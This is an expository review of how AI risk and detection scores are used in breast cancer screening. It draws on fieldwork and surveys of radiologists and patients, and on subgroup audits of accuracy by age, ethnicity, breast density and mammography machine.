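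Some risk estimates appear to conflict because they cover different time spans. Older American rules for MRI use a lifetime risk above 20%, while Clairity Breast estimates risk over five years. A 40-year-old with several affected relatives may have a lifetime risk of 22% and a five-year risk of 1.2%. Both figures can be correct because she has many years ahead of her in which the risk will rise.

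When two risk scores for the same five years disagree, good calibration does not show which one to believe. Suppose an older calculator gives 1,000 women a 2% risk, and 20 of them develop cancer. If an image model gives half of them 1% and half 3%, and five women in the first group and 15 in the second develop cancer, both models are well calibrated but the image score is the better guide. The older calculator can also be the better guide, for instance if it accounts for family history. Among 1,000 women with an image score of 1%, ten may develop cancer as predicted, but eight of those ten may be among the 500 with a family history. The image score would then be right on average but too low for the women with a family history, 1.6% of whom developed cancer. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow women who have both scores.

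Until they have done so, the cautious approach is to let either score raise a woman's level of care but neither lower it. A strong family history or a known mutation would still qualify her for extra imaging, whatever her image score. This protects women from a falsely low score, but each calculator a clinic adds increases the number of women who qualify and the number of false alarms. Averaging the two scores, or multiplying the image score by the extra risk that a family history usually carries, has no better basis. The tissue may already reflect some of the inherited risk, so the doctor could count it twice.

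A better solution is to combine the information before producing a score. *Identification of Women at High Risk of Breast Cancer* (2020) did this with a model based on mammographic features and differences between the breasts. Its AUC for predicting cancer within two years of a negative screen was 0.74 with lifestyle factors and family history added, and 0.77 with genetic data as well. The women it rated as high-risk had eight times the risk of those in the general group, and their cancers were more often 20 mm or larger. Gudmundsson reports that the Karolinska team also plans to add genetic information. With a combined score, the doctor doesn't have to reconcile two numbers, but it is even harder for her to tell why the result is high.

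### A different score next year

A woman who is screened regularly will accumulate risk scores, and the trend may be more informative than any single score. Imaging Technology News' *Researchers* (2026) describes a study in *Radiology* in which image-based scores changed differently over the years in women who developed cancer than in those who did not. This supports looking at the trend, but Clairity Breast calculates its percentage from a single screening mammogram, so the clinician has to compare one year with the next.

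A fixed threshold is a poor way to judge changes in a woman's score over time. A woman whose score rises from 0.8% to 1.6% has twice the predicted risk but remains below the 1.7% threshold. Another woman crosses it when her score rises from 1.6% to 1.8%, an increase of only two predicted cancers per 1,000 women. That increase could reflect a real change in her breasts, a slightly different position in the machine, new equipment or a software update. With an opaque model, the doctor cannot tell which of these changed the score.

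Repeated testing also increases the number of women who are ever labelled high-risk. Suppose a woman's true risk stays at 1.7% and her scores vary at random around it, so that each has an even chance of exceeding the threshold. Over five annual screens, the chance of at least one high score is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. Requiring two high scores in a row would reduce the number of women labelled high-risk, but it would delay further testing by a year for any woman whose first high score came from a tumour.

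A clear MRI makes a hidden tumour much less likely, but the woman's next mammogram may produce the same high score because the tissue looks the same. The doctor then has to decide whether the score justifies another MRI. In ScreenTrustMRI, each woman in the MRI group had only one. For extremely dense breasts, the European society suggests repeating MRI at least every four years, and preferably every two or three, but that schedule is meant for density, which is a stable property of the breast. A high AISmartDensity score can come from stable tissue or from signs of a tumour that the MRI has since ruled out. The score's three parts could help a doctor decide which applies, but a single five-year percentage has no such breakdown.

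## Fieldwork, interviews and surveys: what clinicians do and say

Trials and routine records show what radiologists decided, but rarely what they did just after a mark or score appeared, or why they dismissed it. Some researchers have therefore watched radiologists at work. Others have used interviews and surveys to ask what radiologists think of AI and what they would like to know about its output. Radiologists' answers do not always match what they do in practice.

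### Three departments with unexplained tools

The most detailed observations come from *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), which reports ten months of fieldwork at a large American teaching hospital, beginning in January 2019. The researchers spent over 500 hours with 40 radiologists, watched them work through more than 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Because the radiologists were also training younger doctors, they often explained their reasoning aloud.

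The radiologists worked in three departments. One looked for breast cancer on mammograms, one looked for lung cancer on CT scans, and one estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. Each department had a neural-network tool that published studies had found to perform about as well as radiologists, and none of the tools gave reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the tool's result.

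The breast radiologists each assessed over 100 patients a day and spent an average of less than three minutes on a case. With one click, they could display shapes over the spots that the tool classified as malignant, with no further information. The radiologist and the tool disagreed in most cases, usually because the tool had marked extra spots. One radiologist wondered why it had marked some calcifications but not others: "They all look identical to me." Another said she had "no idea what it's thinking" after comparing a marked area with normal tissue elsewhere in the image.

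The clinicians mostly dismissed the tool's marks after a quick look, which one called "blowing it off". They also gave little weight to the absence of a mark. One said you could not skip the biopsy of a worrying area just because the tool had not marked it. After years of checking false alarms, most thought the tool only added a step to their work.

The lung radiologists also disagreed with their tool in most cases and had the same questions about it. One asked how the tool determined that one spot was a nodule (a small round growth) and another was not. But they examined its marks closely by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. One radiologist rejected one of three marks on spots he had not reported and added the other two to his findings. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a colleague messaged and then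 phoned the technician, and reluctantly wrote her report without it.

In the bone-age department, radiologists compared each X-ray with a textbook that has one standard picture for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and the radiologists could not see how anyone could be so precise. When they disagreed with it, they looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, and rarely changed their minds.

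### Why the lung radiologists looked again

Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung radiologists' checks "AI interrogation practices". They suggest that radiologists are more likely to make these checks if the tool can reduce their uncertainty, they have time, and their other equipment gives them something to check the tool's results against. A CT scan consists of many thin slices that a radiologist can view from several directions, whereas a hand X-ray is a single image.

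The kind of uncertainty seems to matter a good deal. The lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and a mark on the image helps directly with that. Once they had found one, they had fairly explicit criteria for judging it, such as whether it was larger than 5 mm or had grown. The breast radiologists also worried about overlooking something, but they found it harder still to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and a mark is little help with that decision.

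The lung department shows that radiologists can use an unexplained result if they have a way to check it. It is less clear that checking made the tool useful. The lung radiologists may have checked the marks because they had already found the tool useful. One of them said she always went back to it because "every now and then it picks up something real". The breast radiologists may have stopped checking because they had seen so many false marks. The departments differed in disease, images, workload and software, so a comparison of three departments cannot separate these explanations.

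The study also does not show that the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss the marks, because the researchers had no long-term patient outcomes. In one case, a radiologist had asked a woman to return because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the spot benign after seeing the new images. Following the tool might have spared the woman a visit, but nobody could be sure without knowing what happened to her later. In screening, most marks are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses nearly all of them will usually be right.

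The study covers one well-resourced hospital, and the tools it examined are now old. The breast tool displayed shapes without a score, which is closer to the marks of the earlier CAD software than to the output of current products.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that ignoring a tool's results and accepting them without thought are both much closer to automation than to collaboration. This fairly describes unthinking acceptance, but a radiologist who ignores every mark is making the decision alone, and her patients get roughly the care they would have had without the tool.

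### Learning what the software tends to mark

Radiologists in Denmark's Capital Region use newer software, which scores every mammogram and replaces one of the two readers when the score is low. *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, by Galsgaard and Buch, follows five breast radiologists at a hospital north of Copenhagen while the system was being introduced in 2022 and 2023. The anthropologist Perle Møhl spent five months in a Danish screening service, which she describes in the University of Helsinki's *When AI meets radiologists*. She worked in the same region, possibly in the same department, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than if they had been done in separate places.

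A few of the radiologists Møhl observed said they ignored the marks, and she saw them skip the last screen, where the marks are clearest. Others, including some of the most experienced, studied the marks to work out what the software regularly missed or misread. This took extra time, and they had very little to spare.

Some patterns in AI's false marks are easy to recognise. Kristensen, in *Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?*, lists surgical scars, breast implants, calcifications, blood vessels and lymph nodes as common causes. In a survey of American radiologists by Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, 76% named surgical scars as a source of false positives and 69% named benign calcifications. Respondents also most often named calcifications (62%) as what AI was best at detecting.

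Møhl gives two reasons why the Danish software made such mistakes. It processed each view of the breast separately, so several harmless structures that overlapped in one view could look like a single growth. A radiologist who combines the two views in her mind can often see that the structures lie apart. The software also had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

This kind of knowledge partly makes up for the lack of an explanation. A radiologist who sees a mark on an old scar can make a good guess at why it is there without knowing how the prediction was calculated. But she can only do this for mistakes she recognises. If the marked tissue looks normal, she has no basis for a guess, as in the London study, where readers dismissed most flags on cancers that were found later. Rules of thumb can also mislead, because calcifications are a common cause of false alarms but are sometimes a sign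 of cancer.

Radiologists mostly have to work out these patterns for themselves. According to Kristensen, they have no general guidelines or training for checking the software's results. Some of the radiologists she spoke to had approached her because they were worried about the coming changes, so her account may be more critical than the average Danish radiologist's.

### When the screen reveals who read first

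In double reading, neither radiologist is supposed to know what the other concluded. The radiologists whom Galsgaard and Buch observed could tell whether the first reader was a colleague or the software, because the first reader's name was on the screen. The software was listed for mammograms with a low score, and a colleague for those with a medium or high score. Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, write that the second reader cannot tell whether the first was a person or the software, but they base their description of the Danish system on policy and press documents.

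One radiologist, whom the researchers call Theta, read the images more carefully when the screen showed a colleague's name. When it showed the software's name, Theta zoomed in on the marks and checked them for errors instead of reading the whole image objectively. Another radiologist, Sigma, found it reassuring to see the software listed and considered it "much safer than the junior radiologist readers".

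Theta was also more likely to recall a woman with a medium score, even without seeing anything on the mammogram that would justify it. In such a case, the score changes the decision, and the radiologist has no finding to give as a reason. The region's overall recall rate fell after it introduced the software, which is compatible with Theta's account because radiologists could have recalled more women with medium scores but fewer of the many women with low scores.

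A near miss changed how another radiologist, Eta, worked. Two colleagues had overlooked a large tumour in an area the software had marked. They recalled the woman only because they had noticed something else in the same breast, and Eta discovered the tumour at the follow-up examination. Eta now rechecks the software's marks and spends much more time on each mammogram. One case is weak evidence of how often the marks are right, but radiologists get so little feedback that a case like this can strongly influence them.

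### Responsibility and training

The head of the Danish department told Galsgaard and Buch that responsibility is "always the doctor's and the doctor's alone". The radiologists accepted this in principle, but none was clear about what would happen if they and the software both missed a cancer. Two radiologists used to share responsibility for a negative result, but now usually only one is responsible when a woman has a low score. A radiologist with over 30 years' experience, who often ignored the software because it slowed the work down, feared that radiologists would one day still be held responsible even though the software had the authority.

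It is hard to add human checks to a system meant to save time, as happened at the other hospital Galsgaard and Buch studied. Software there graded arthritis on knee X-rays, and radiographers, who don't normally interpret images, passed the result on to the patient. On the first day, a senior radiographer disagreed with the software's diagnosis, and a radiologist confirmed that the radiographer was right. The managers considered having staff verify every result, but this would have cancelled out the time savings. They kept the original procedure and decided not to draw attention to the error. At least one radiographer started checking the X-rays anyway, although it was not part of the job.

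Danish radiologists also worry about how trainees will learn. Only experienced radiologists read the low-scoring mammograms, so trainees see only those with medium or high scores. Most of these are also normal, as Møhl notes, but trainees no longer see the thousands of unremarkable mammograms from which their older colleagues learned what normal tissue looks like. The head of the department that Galsgaard and Buch studied came to see this loss of training as an unintended consequence of the system. The concern is plausible, but neither study tested whether trainees had become less accurate.

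### How many use AI, and what they say it does

Surveys can reach hundreds of people, whereas fieldwork covers a few dozen at most. For a survey published in August 2026, Azadeh Elmi of the University of California, San Diego, and her colleagues questioned 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, an American professional body. According to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, 47% had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer, 11% planned to, and 42% had not. Cost was the most common obstacle, named by 53%. The table compares the benefits that users reported with those that non-users expected.

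| | Users who reported it | Non-users who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer recalls | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Fewer biopsies | 9.1% | 36.4% |
| Less burnout | 29.4% | 56.0% |

The two columns describe different people, and nobody asked the users what they had expected beforehand, so the difference between the columns doesn't establish that users were disappointed after adoption. The users also gave impressions rather than measured rates, and a radiologist could hardly notice from daily work a change as small as the rise in recalls at the American sites that introduced DeepHealth's software. Still, the users' modest answers fit that rise better than the non-users' hopes do.

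Adoption is also a poor measure of use. In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, every breast radiologist opened the tool's results and so would have counted as a user, but they mostly ignored what they saw.

Surveys like this one are vulnerable to response bias, because people with strong views or direct experience may be more likely to answer. Nenow and colleagues surveyed the same society in May 2024, and only 162 of its 2,264 members (7.2%) responded. Of those, 90 (56%) used AI, a higher share than in the survey published later. Adoption is unlikely to have fallen, so the difference probably comes from who answered or how the questions were worded. Depending on how many nonrespondents used AI, the true share among all members could have been anywhere from 4% to 97%. The 215 people in the newer survey would be less than a tenth of a membership that size.

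Dawar's *Radiologist Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a late 2025 survey of radiologists in PRISM, an American randomised trial of the AI software Transpara. Of the 119 radiologists surveyed, 118 answered, before they had begun using the software. They were optimistic, and 94% considered the newer AI tools helpful, compared with 60% for traditional CAD. They all worked at academic centres and had joined a trial of AI, so other radiologists may be less enthusiastic.

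Of the radiologists in PRISM, 65% were concerned that AI would lead them to flag too much, and only 8% that it would lead them to miss cancers. The American recall figures and Theta's experience give some support to the first concern. But in the Swedish reading experiment, the software mostly led radiologists to drop recalls, including some for women who had cancer, an error that few in PRISM seem to have expected.

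### What radiologists want to know about a score

Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, asked Swedish breast radiologists which information would help them decide how far to trust an AI assessment. Of the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, 47 answered in late 2021, and about half of the respondents had used AI in breast imaging. The table gives the share who said each kind of information would help to a high or somewhat high degree.

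| Information | Share |
|---|---|
| How the system continues to learn after its introduction | 83% |
| Which data the developers trained it on | 77% |
| What in the image caused the score | 74% |
| How people labelled the training data | 74% |
| Which professions took part in its development | 68% |
| What would have to differ in the image to change the score | 60% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36% |

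About three-quarters of the radiologists wanted to know the cause of a score, but nearly as many wanted almost everything else on the list. They rated each item separately and without trade-offs, so the survey cannot show whether they would spend time on an explanation during a busy reading session. A companion paper from the same survey, *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, warns that people with stronger opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond.

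In their written comments, several radiologists wanted proof that the system worked with their own mammography equipment, or a chance to test it on their own cases first, rather than reasons for its scores. One argued that explaining a score is not really the radiologist's concern, since few radiologists understand the physics and algorithms behind an MRI image either. The comparison is limited, because an MRI scanner produces an image for the radiologist to interpret, whereas the software offers its own interpretation. Radiologists in Singapore had most confidence in systems tested on local patients (Goh, Ng and colleagues, 2025, *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*).

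An older American study asked radiologists to choose between hypothetical products, which is closer to a real decision than rating a list. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* reports that 66 of the 150 radiologists invited took part. They preferred software that balanced sensitivity and specificity, finding 94% of cancers while marking less than a quarter of examinations, and they preferred to see its marks only after finishing their own reading. For predicting future risk, they had a very weak preference for models that combine the image with clinical data, at a probability of 51%.

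Radiologists' behavior suggests a narrower demand for explanations than the Swedish survey does. In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, radiologists in all three departments asked aloud why a tool had produced its result, so the wish for reasons does not appear only in survey answers. None of them could find out. The developers of the bone-age algorithm could have shown which parts of the X-ray mattered most, but the hospital had not installed that feature. The lung radiologists managed without reasons because they could examine the marked spot themselves. In the online experiment that logged radiologists' clicks, most opened a heatmap but few looked at a chart of the features behind the suggestion. Radiologists seem to want something they can quickly check against the image, and they may not read a longer account of the model's reasoning.

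Radiologists also report confidence in their own judgement, which may be too high. Two-thirds of the Swedish respondents thought they were competent to tell whether an AI assessment was correct. In their comments, they saw overconfidence in AI mainly as a danger for inexperienced colleagues, but highly experienced radiologists also followed much of the wrong advice in some of the reading experiments. For *‘Humans think outside the pixels’*, Engström and Viberg Johansson (2024) interviewed seven radiologists during the ScreenTrustCAD trial. These radiologists also felt comfortable handling ambiguous or mistaken results, and they preferred the software as a complement to human readers rather than as an independent reader. They may have felt comfortable partly because they knew they could dismiss the software's flags at consensus discussions, as they usually did when no radiologist had flagged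 the mammogram.

### What screened women ask for

Most women in these surveys accept AI if a radiologist stays involved. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 518 women who came for screening at a Texas medical centre in 2023. About seven in ten approved of AI as a second reader, but fewer than one in 20 were comfortable with AI reading their mammogram alone. According to Applied Radiation Oncology's *A small percentage of Women Trust AI Alone to Interpret Mammograms*, about half wanted AI to review a radiologist's decision to recall them. Women with a close relative who had had breast cancer were more likely to ask for additional reviews. Two-thirds of participants were college graduates, and more educated women were more accepting of AI, so support may be lower among women in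 general.

In a British survey, *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, half of the participants accepted AI-assisted breast imaging and 44.5% accepted AI-assisted triage, but they strongly emphasized the need for oversight by clinicians. People who were comfortable with technology were the most accepting. *Bridging Pixels and Practice*, a review of the wider research, reports that women also want to be told clearly what AI does and who is accountable for its mistakes. These requests are mostly about the people and procedures around the software, so a heatmap would not satisfy them.

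Many women are interested in further testing after receiving a future-risk score. AuntMinnie's *Many women interested in AI-based risk assessment for breast cancer* describes a survey in which 90% of the women found to be at increased risk were interested in additional screening tests. In the same survey, 72% of high-risk women and 50% of those at average risk were interested in genetic testing.

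Women who say they are interested in a test do not always have it. Only about a third of the women invited to the Stockholm MRI trial agreed to take part. More would probably accept a scan outside a trial, but the survey's 90% is likely too high.

Women also preferred to hear about their risk from their own clinical providers. For many American women, that provider would be a family doctor or gynaecologist who was not involved in producing the score and was not trained to read mammograms. None of these surveys asked referring doctors what they would need to know to explain a score or choose the next step.

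## Subgroup audits: for whom the scores are less accurate

Published accuracy figures are averages over all the women in a test. A model with a good average can still be less accurate for women of a certain age, ethnicity or breast density, or for images from a certain make of X-ray machine. Researchers check for this by dividing a large collection of past mammograms into groups and measuring the model's accuracy in each. These subgroup audits matter because the clinicians who use the scores have almost no chance of noticing these differences themselves.

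### What one clinic could notice

Suppose a model finds 80% of cancers in most women but only 70% in a group that accounts for a tenth of all cancers. Its overall sensitivity is 79%, so the gap barely shows. A radiologist who reads as much as the median Norwegian reader sees about 19 cancers a year, about two of them in this group. Among the women whose mammograms she reads, the model would miss about one more cancer every five years than if it were equally sensitive in both groups.

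A whole clinic has more data, but still very little. The number of cancers it needs to detect a drop in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁ is roughly:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a drop that isn't there at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the clinic an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a drop from 80% to 70%, n is 137. The table shows how long a clinic would need if it screens 10,000 women a year and six of every 1,000 have cancer.

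| Group's share of the women | Cancers in the group per year | Years to reach 137 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 5 |
| 10% | 6 | 23 |
| 5% | 3 | 46 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 114 |

Software is unlikely to stay in use for 23 years, but a national programme could get the answer much sooner. England's programme finds about 19,300 cancers a year, so a group that accounts for 2% of them would reach 137 cancers in just over four months if every site used the same model and recorded each woman's group.

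Extra false alarms are far easier to detect, because most women are healthy. If a model wrongly flags 7% of healthy women overall but 10% in one group, the same formula gives a required sample of about 630 women from that group. The clinic in the table would screen that many in under eight months, even if the group made up only a tenth of its women. A clinic can therefore check whether a model raises more false alarms in a minority group, but not whether it misses more of the group's cancers.

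### Ranking, calibration and false alarms

A model can be equally accurate for two groups by one measure but not by another. It may rank women equally well in both groups, giving the same AUC, but be well calibrated in only one. The false-alarm rate can also differ even when the ranking is equally good, because it depends on where the cut-off falls among a group's scores.

*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of a commercial tomosynthesis model. It ran Lunit's software on 163,449 past screens from Emory University's hospitals in Atlanta, including 1,368 with a cancer that screening had found. Lunit partly funded the work, and some of its authors came from Lunit. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

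| | Under 50 | 50 to 75 | Over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 72% | 81% |
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Flagged women who have cancer | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Unflagged women who have cancer, per 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

In the study by Brown-Mulry and colleagues, healthy women over 75 were more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as those under 50. The paper concludes that performance was robust across age groups, which is true of the AUC but not of the false alarm rate.

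A flagged woman is about equally likely to have cancer at any age. The false-alarm rate is higher in older women, but cancer is also more common among them, so the higher rate is not a reason to take their flags less seriously. Among unflagged women, however, those over 75 are almost twice as likely to have cancer as those under 50, even though the model finds a larger share of the cancers in the older group.

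*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), an audit on two research datasets, also found that a model can do worse for a subgroup on one measure and better on another. The AUC was lower in women under 40 than in women in their seventies, but the PPV was higher. An unusual mix of cases among the youngest women may have made the model look better than it is. Setting a separate cut-off for one age group raised sensitivity in that group by 4.7%, but it remained well below the average. A separate cut-off can correct for scores that are too high or too low across a group, but not for poor ranking of the women within it.

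Future-risk scores can also show the opposite combination, with good calibration but weak ranking. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* followed 3,110 Mexican women, 76 of whom developed cancer. Mirai had predicted about 77 cases, so its calibration was nearly perfect on average. Its ranking was weak, with a C-index of 0.63. The C-index extends the AUC to cover several years, and guessing again gives 0.5. A clinic could have used the scores to estimate how many cancers to expect, but they were a poor guide to which women would develop them.

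### Race and ethnicity

In the Emory audit, the model wrongly flagged 7% of both Black and white women without cancer, and the AUCs were 0.91 and 0.92. Sensitivity was 71% for Black women and 77% for white women. Brown-Mulry and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in performance by race. But by a rough calculation from their figures, chance alone would produce a sensitivity gap this large less than one time in 20. Because the audit compared so many groups, one such gap is not strong evidence of a real difference. It still deserves a second study, because at the white women's rate the model would have flagged about 39 more of the Black women's 653 cancers. Only 4% of the patients in the model's training data were Black, compared with 46% of the Emory screens.

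For Asian women, sensitivity was 69%, but with only 61 cancers the true figure could be from 57% to 81%. All these sensitivities exclude interval cancers. If radiologists miss more cancers in one group, an audit that counts only the cancers they found cannot show whether the model misses them too.

A study led by Derek Nguyen examined only false positives. His team ran ProFound AI on tomosynthesis screens of 4,855 women without cancer, with roughly similar numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic women. Healthcare in Europe reports that false-positive suspicion scores were more common in Black women than in white women and less common in Asian women. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood of False-Positive* gives the increase for Black women as 50%, which is an increase in odds. If the software flagged 10% of healthy white women, odds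 1.5 times as high would mean it flagged about 14% of healthy Black women.

The software's one-year risk score was also "false-positive" more often in Black women, and over three times as often in women aged 61 to 70 as in those aged 51 to 60. The age result is weak evidence of a fault, because risk rises with age and most women with a correctly high score stay healthy, so some healthy women in their sixties are expected to have high scores. This explanation works less well for race, since Black women in the United States have a lower reported incidence of breast cancer than white women.

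ASSURE, the American study of AI marks combined with a specialist's second look, measured results in practice. The table uses counts from Louis and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| | Cancers found per 1,000, before and with AI | Recalls per 1,000, before and with AI | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, non-Hispanic | 4.5, 5.4 | 105, 110 | 6 |
| Hispanic | 3.4, 4.1 | 108, 118 | 14 |
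| White, non-Hispanic | 5.7, 6.9 | 96, 100 | 4 |
| Non-dense breasts | 4.2, 5.1 | 79, 84 | 6 |
| Dense breasts | 5.0, 6.2 | 137, 146 | 8 |

Detection rose by 20% to 23% in every group, and Louis and colleagues describe the benefit as equitable. Hispanic women had about three times as many extra recalls for each extra cancer detected as white women. That ratio is imprecise because the true rise in detection among Hispanic women could have been anywhere from 1% to 47%. There was no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the effect of the AI.

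ASSURE also cannot show whether radiologists missed more cancers in some groups, because it has no data on interval cancers. Radiologists found fewer cancers per 1,000 Black women than per 1,000 white women, both before and after the change. Either lower incidence or a higher share of missed cancers would explain this difference, and an equal percentage rise in detection is compatible with both. This matters because Black women in the United States die of breast cancer more often than white women despite their lower incidence.

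British audits have longer follow-up but include few women from some groups. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's model with the first human reader on mammograms from 115,973 women, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. They found no systematic disadvantage by age, ethnicity, breast density or deprivation. The model flagged somewhat too many Asian women and women in their fifties, mostly at cut-offs outside the range the study used.

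Two groups failed the test, which required the model's sensitivity to be at most five points below the reader's. One was women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers. The other was women from the most deprived tenth of areas. The model's sensitivity for them was seven points higher than the reader's, but they had so few cancers that the confidence interval extended to ten points lower. A failed test in a small group can therefore mean only that there were too few cancers to tell whether the model is less accurate. The same can be true of an audit that finds no difference. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant differences by age, race or density among 202 patients, but a group with 25 cancers would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

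Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, which they say would come from 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At their own study's rate of 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take 20,000 to 26,000 examinations.

*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) covers 306,839 examinations from three English centres but has ethnicity data from only one. In a simulation led by the software's developer, the model replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. Detection fell slightly, from 9.9 to 9.6 per 1,000 white women and from 8.0 to 7.9 per 1,000 other women, and both changes were within the study's margin. These results are reassuring about the procedure but are weaker evidence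 about the model, because a second person read every mammogram on which the model and the first reader disagreed. Combining Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity women into one group could also hide a problem affecting only one of those groups.

### Dense breasts

Detection models generally rank mammograms of dense breasts less accurately. In the Emory audit, the AUC fell from 0.95 in the fattiest breasts to 0.87 in the densest, where the model found 62% of the cancers. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems on Swedish mammograms. All three did best in the fattiest breasts and worst in the densest, and better in women over 70 than in women in their forties.

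Dense tissue hides tumours from human readers too, so a model can be least accurate in dense breasts and still improve detection most there. The software that Oberije and colleagues tested flagged 47% of the interval cancers in dense breasts, a higher share than in any other group. Two readers had missed these cancers. In ASSURE, detection rose by about as much in dense breasts as in others. By contrast, Louis and colleagues note that the German PRAIM study found no statistically significant gain in dense breasts.

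*What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives* (Hall, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles compared the false alarms of the Transpara software with those of radiologists reading unaided, on 3,183 tomosynthesis screens. Both wrongly flagged 10% of the examinations, but mostly different ones. Women with dense breasts accounted for 57% of the false alarms that only the radiologists raised and 24% of those that only the software raised. The software more often flagged benign calcifications, which made up 40% of its false findings, while the radiologists' most common false finding was a mass.

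The researchers suggest that the software may be better at telling overlapping dense tissue from a suspicious finding. It may instead just flag dense breasts less often, in which case it would also miss more cancers in them. False alarms alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A reader who uses the software may still benefit from the difference, because she could reconsider a doubtful recall when it does not flag a dense breast. But if its sensitivity in dense breasts is low, she might drop a correct recall.

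Even large studies have few cancers to divide among density categories. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* covered 89,855 Korean women with a mean age of 43.5, and only 143 had cancer within a year. Lunit's software and the radiologists had similar overall sensitivity.

### From one country to another

Mirai has been tested more widely than most commercial models. *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk* describes its validation on 62,185 patients at seven institutions in the United States, Israel, Sweden, Taiwan and Brazil. The C-index ranged from 0.69 to 0.78, and performance was similar in African American and white patients. Results elsewhere have been lower. The Mexican study cites an American test on 2,096 women, many of them African American or at high risk, in which the five-year AUC was 0.65.

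The Mexican result of 0.63 may reflect which women were included and which machines were used, so the study cannot establish that the model failed in a new population. Only 3,110 of 13,028 women met the criteria, which included five years of follow-up, and 14% of those had already had breast cancer. The C-index was 0.63 on Hologic machines and 0.55 on machines from the Italian company IMS, although the IMS figure is based on 11 cancers. The cut-off for the top tenth of scores was 3.3% on the Hologic machines and 1.7% on the others, so a single cut-off would have selected very different shares of the women screened on each type.

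*European validation of an image-derived AI-based short-term risk model*, partly funded by the software company iCAD, tested a commercial model of two-year risk on 8,551 women in Italy, Spain and Germany. The average predicted risk was 1.07% for women who developed cancer and 0.57% for those who did not. The average for healthy women was similar in all three countries. But the researchers had selected the mix of women with and without cancer, and average scores alone do not show whether the predicted risks were accurate.

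In *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution*, Murillo-Ortiz, Padierna and colleagues (2026) tested a detection model, Breast-SlimView, on 2,390 Mexican women and reported a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 70%. These figures measure agreement with radiologists, not accuracy in finding cancer. The radiologists rated 257 women as suspicious and the model 840, including 209 of the same women. The other 631 had no biopsy, so nobody knows how many of them had cancer. The counts also conflict, because the model reportedly cleared 53 women whose biopsies were negative but cleared only 48 of the women the radiologists had rated as suspicious. The study had no comparison group from another country, so it cannot show whether the model is less accurate for Mexican women.

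### The machine and its software

Some of the largest differences between groups come from the mammography machine, not the women. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three makes of machine. They first applied the same cut-off score, 23, to every mammogram.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
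|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at a score of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at a score of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Sensitivity with a cut-off for each machine | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on the Philips machine, but a quarter of ordinary Siemens mammograms scored 21 or more. A radiologist who learned the scale at a Siemens site would be falsely reassured by a score like this at a Philips site. Separate cut-offs narrowed the gap but did not close it, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the software. The Philips group had only 35 cancers, but the radiologists' sensitivity there was 94%, so the images were not unusually hard to read.

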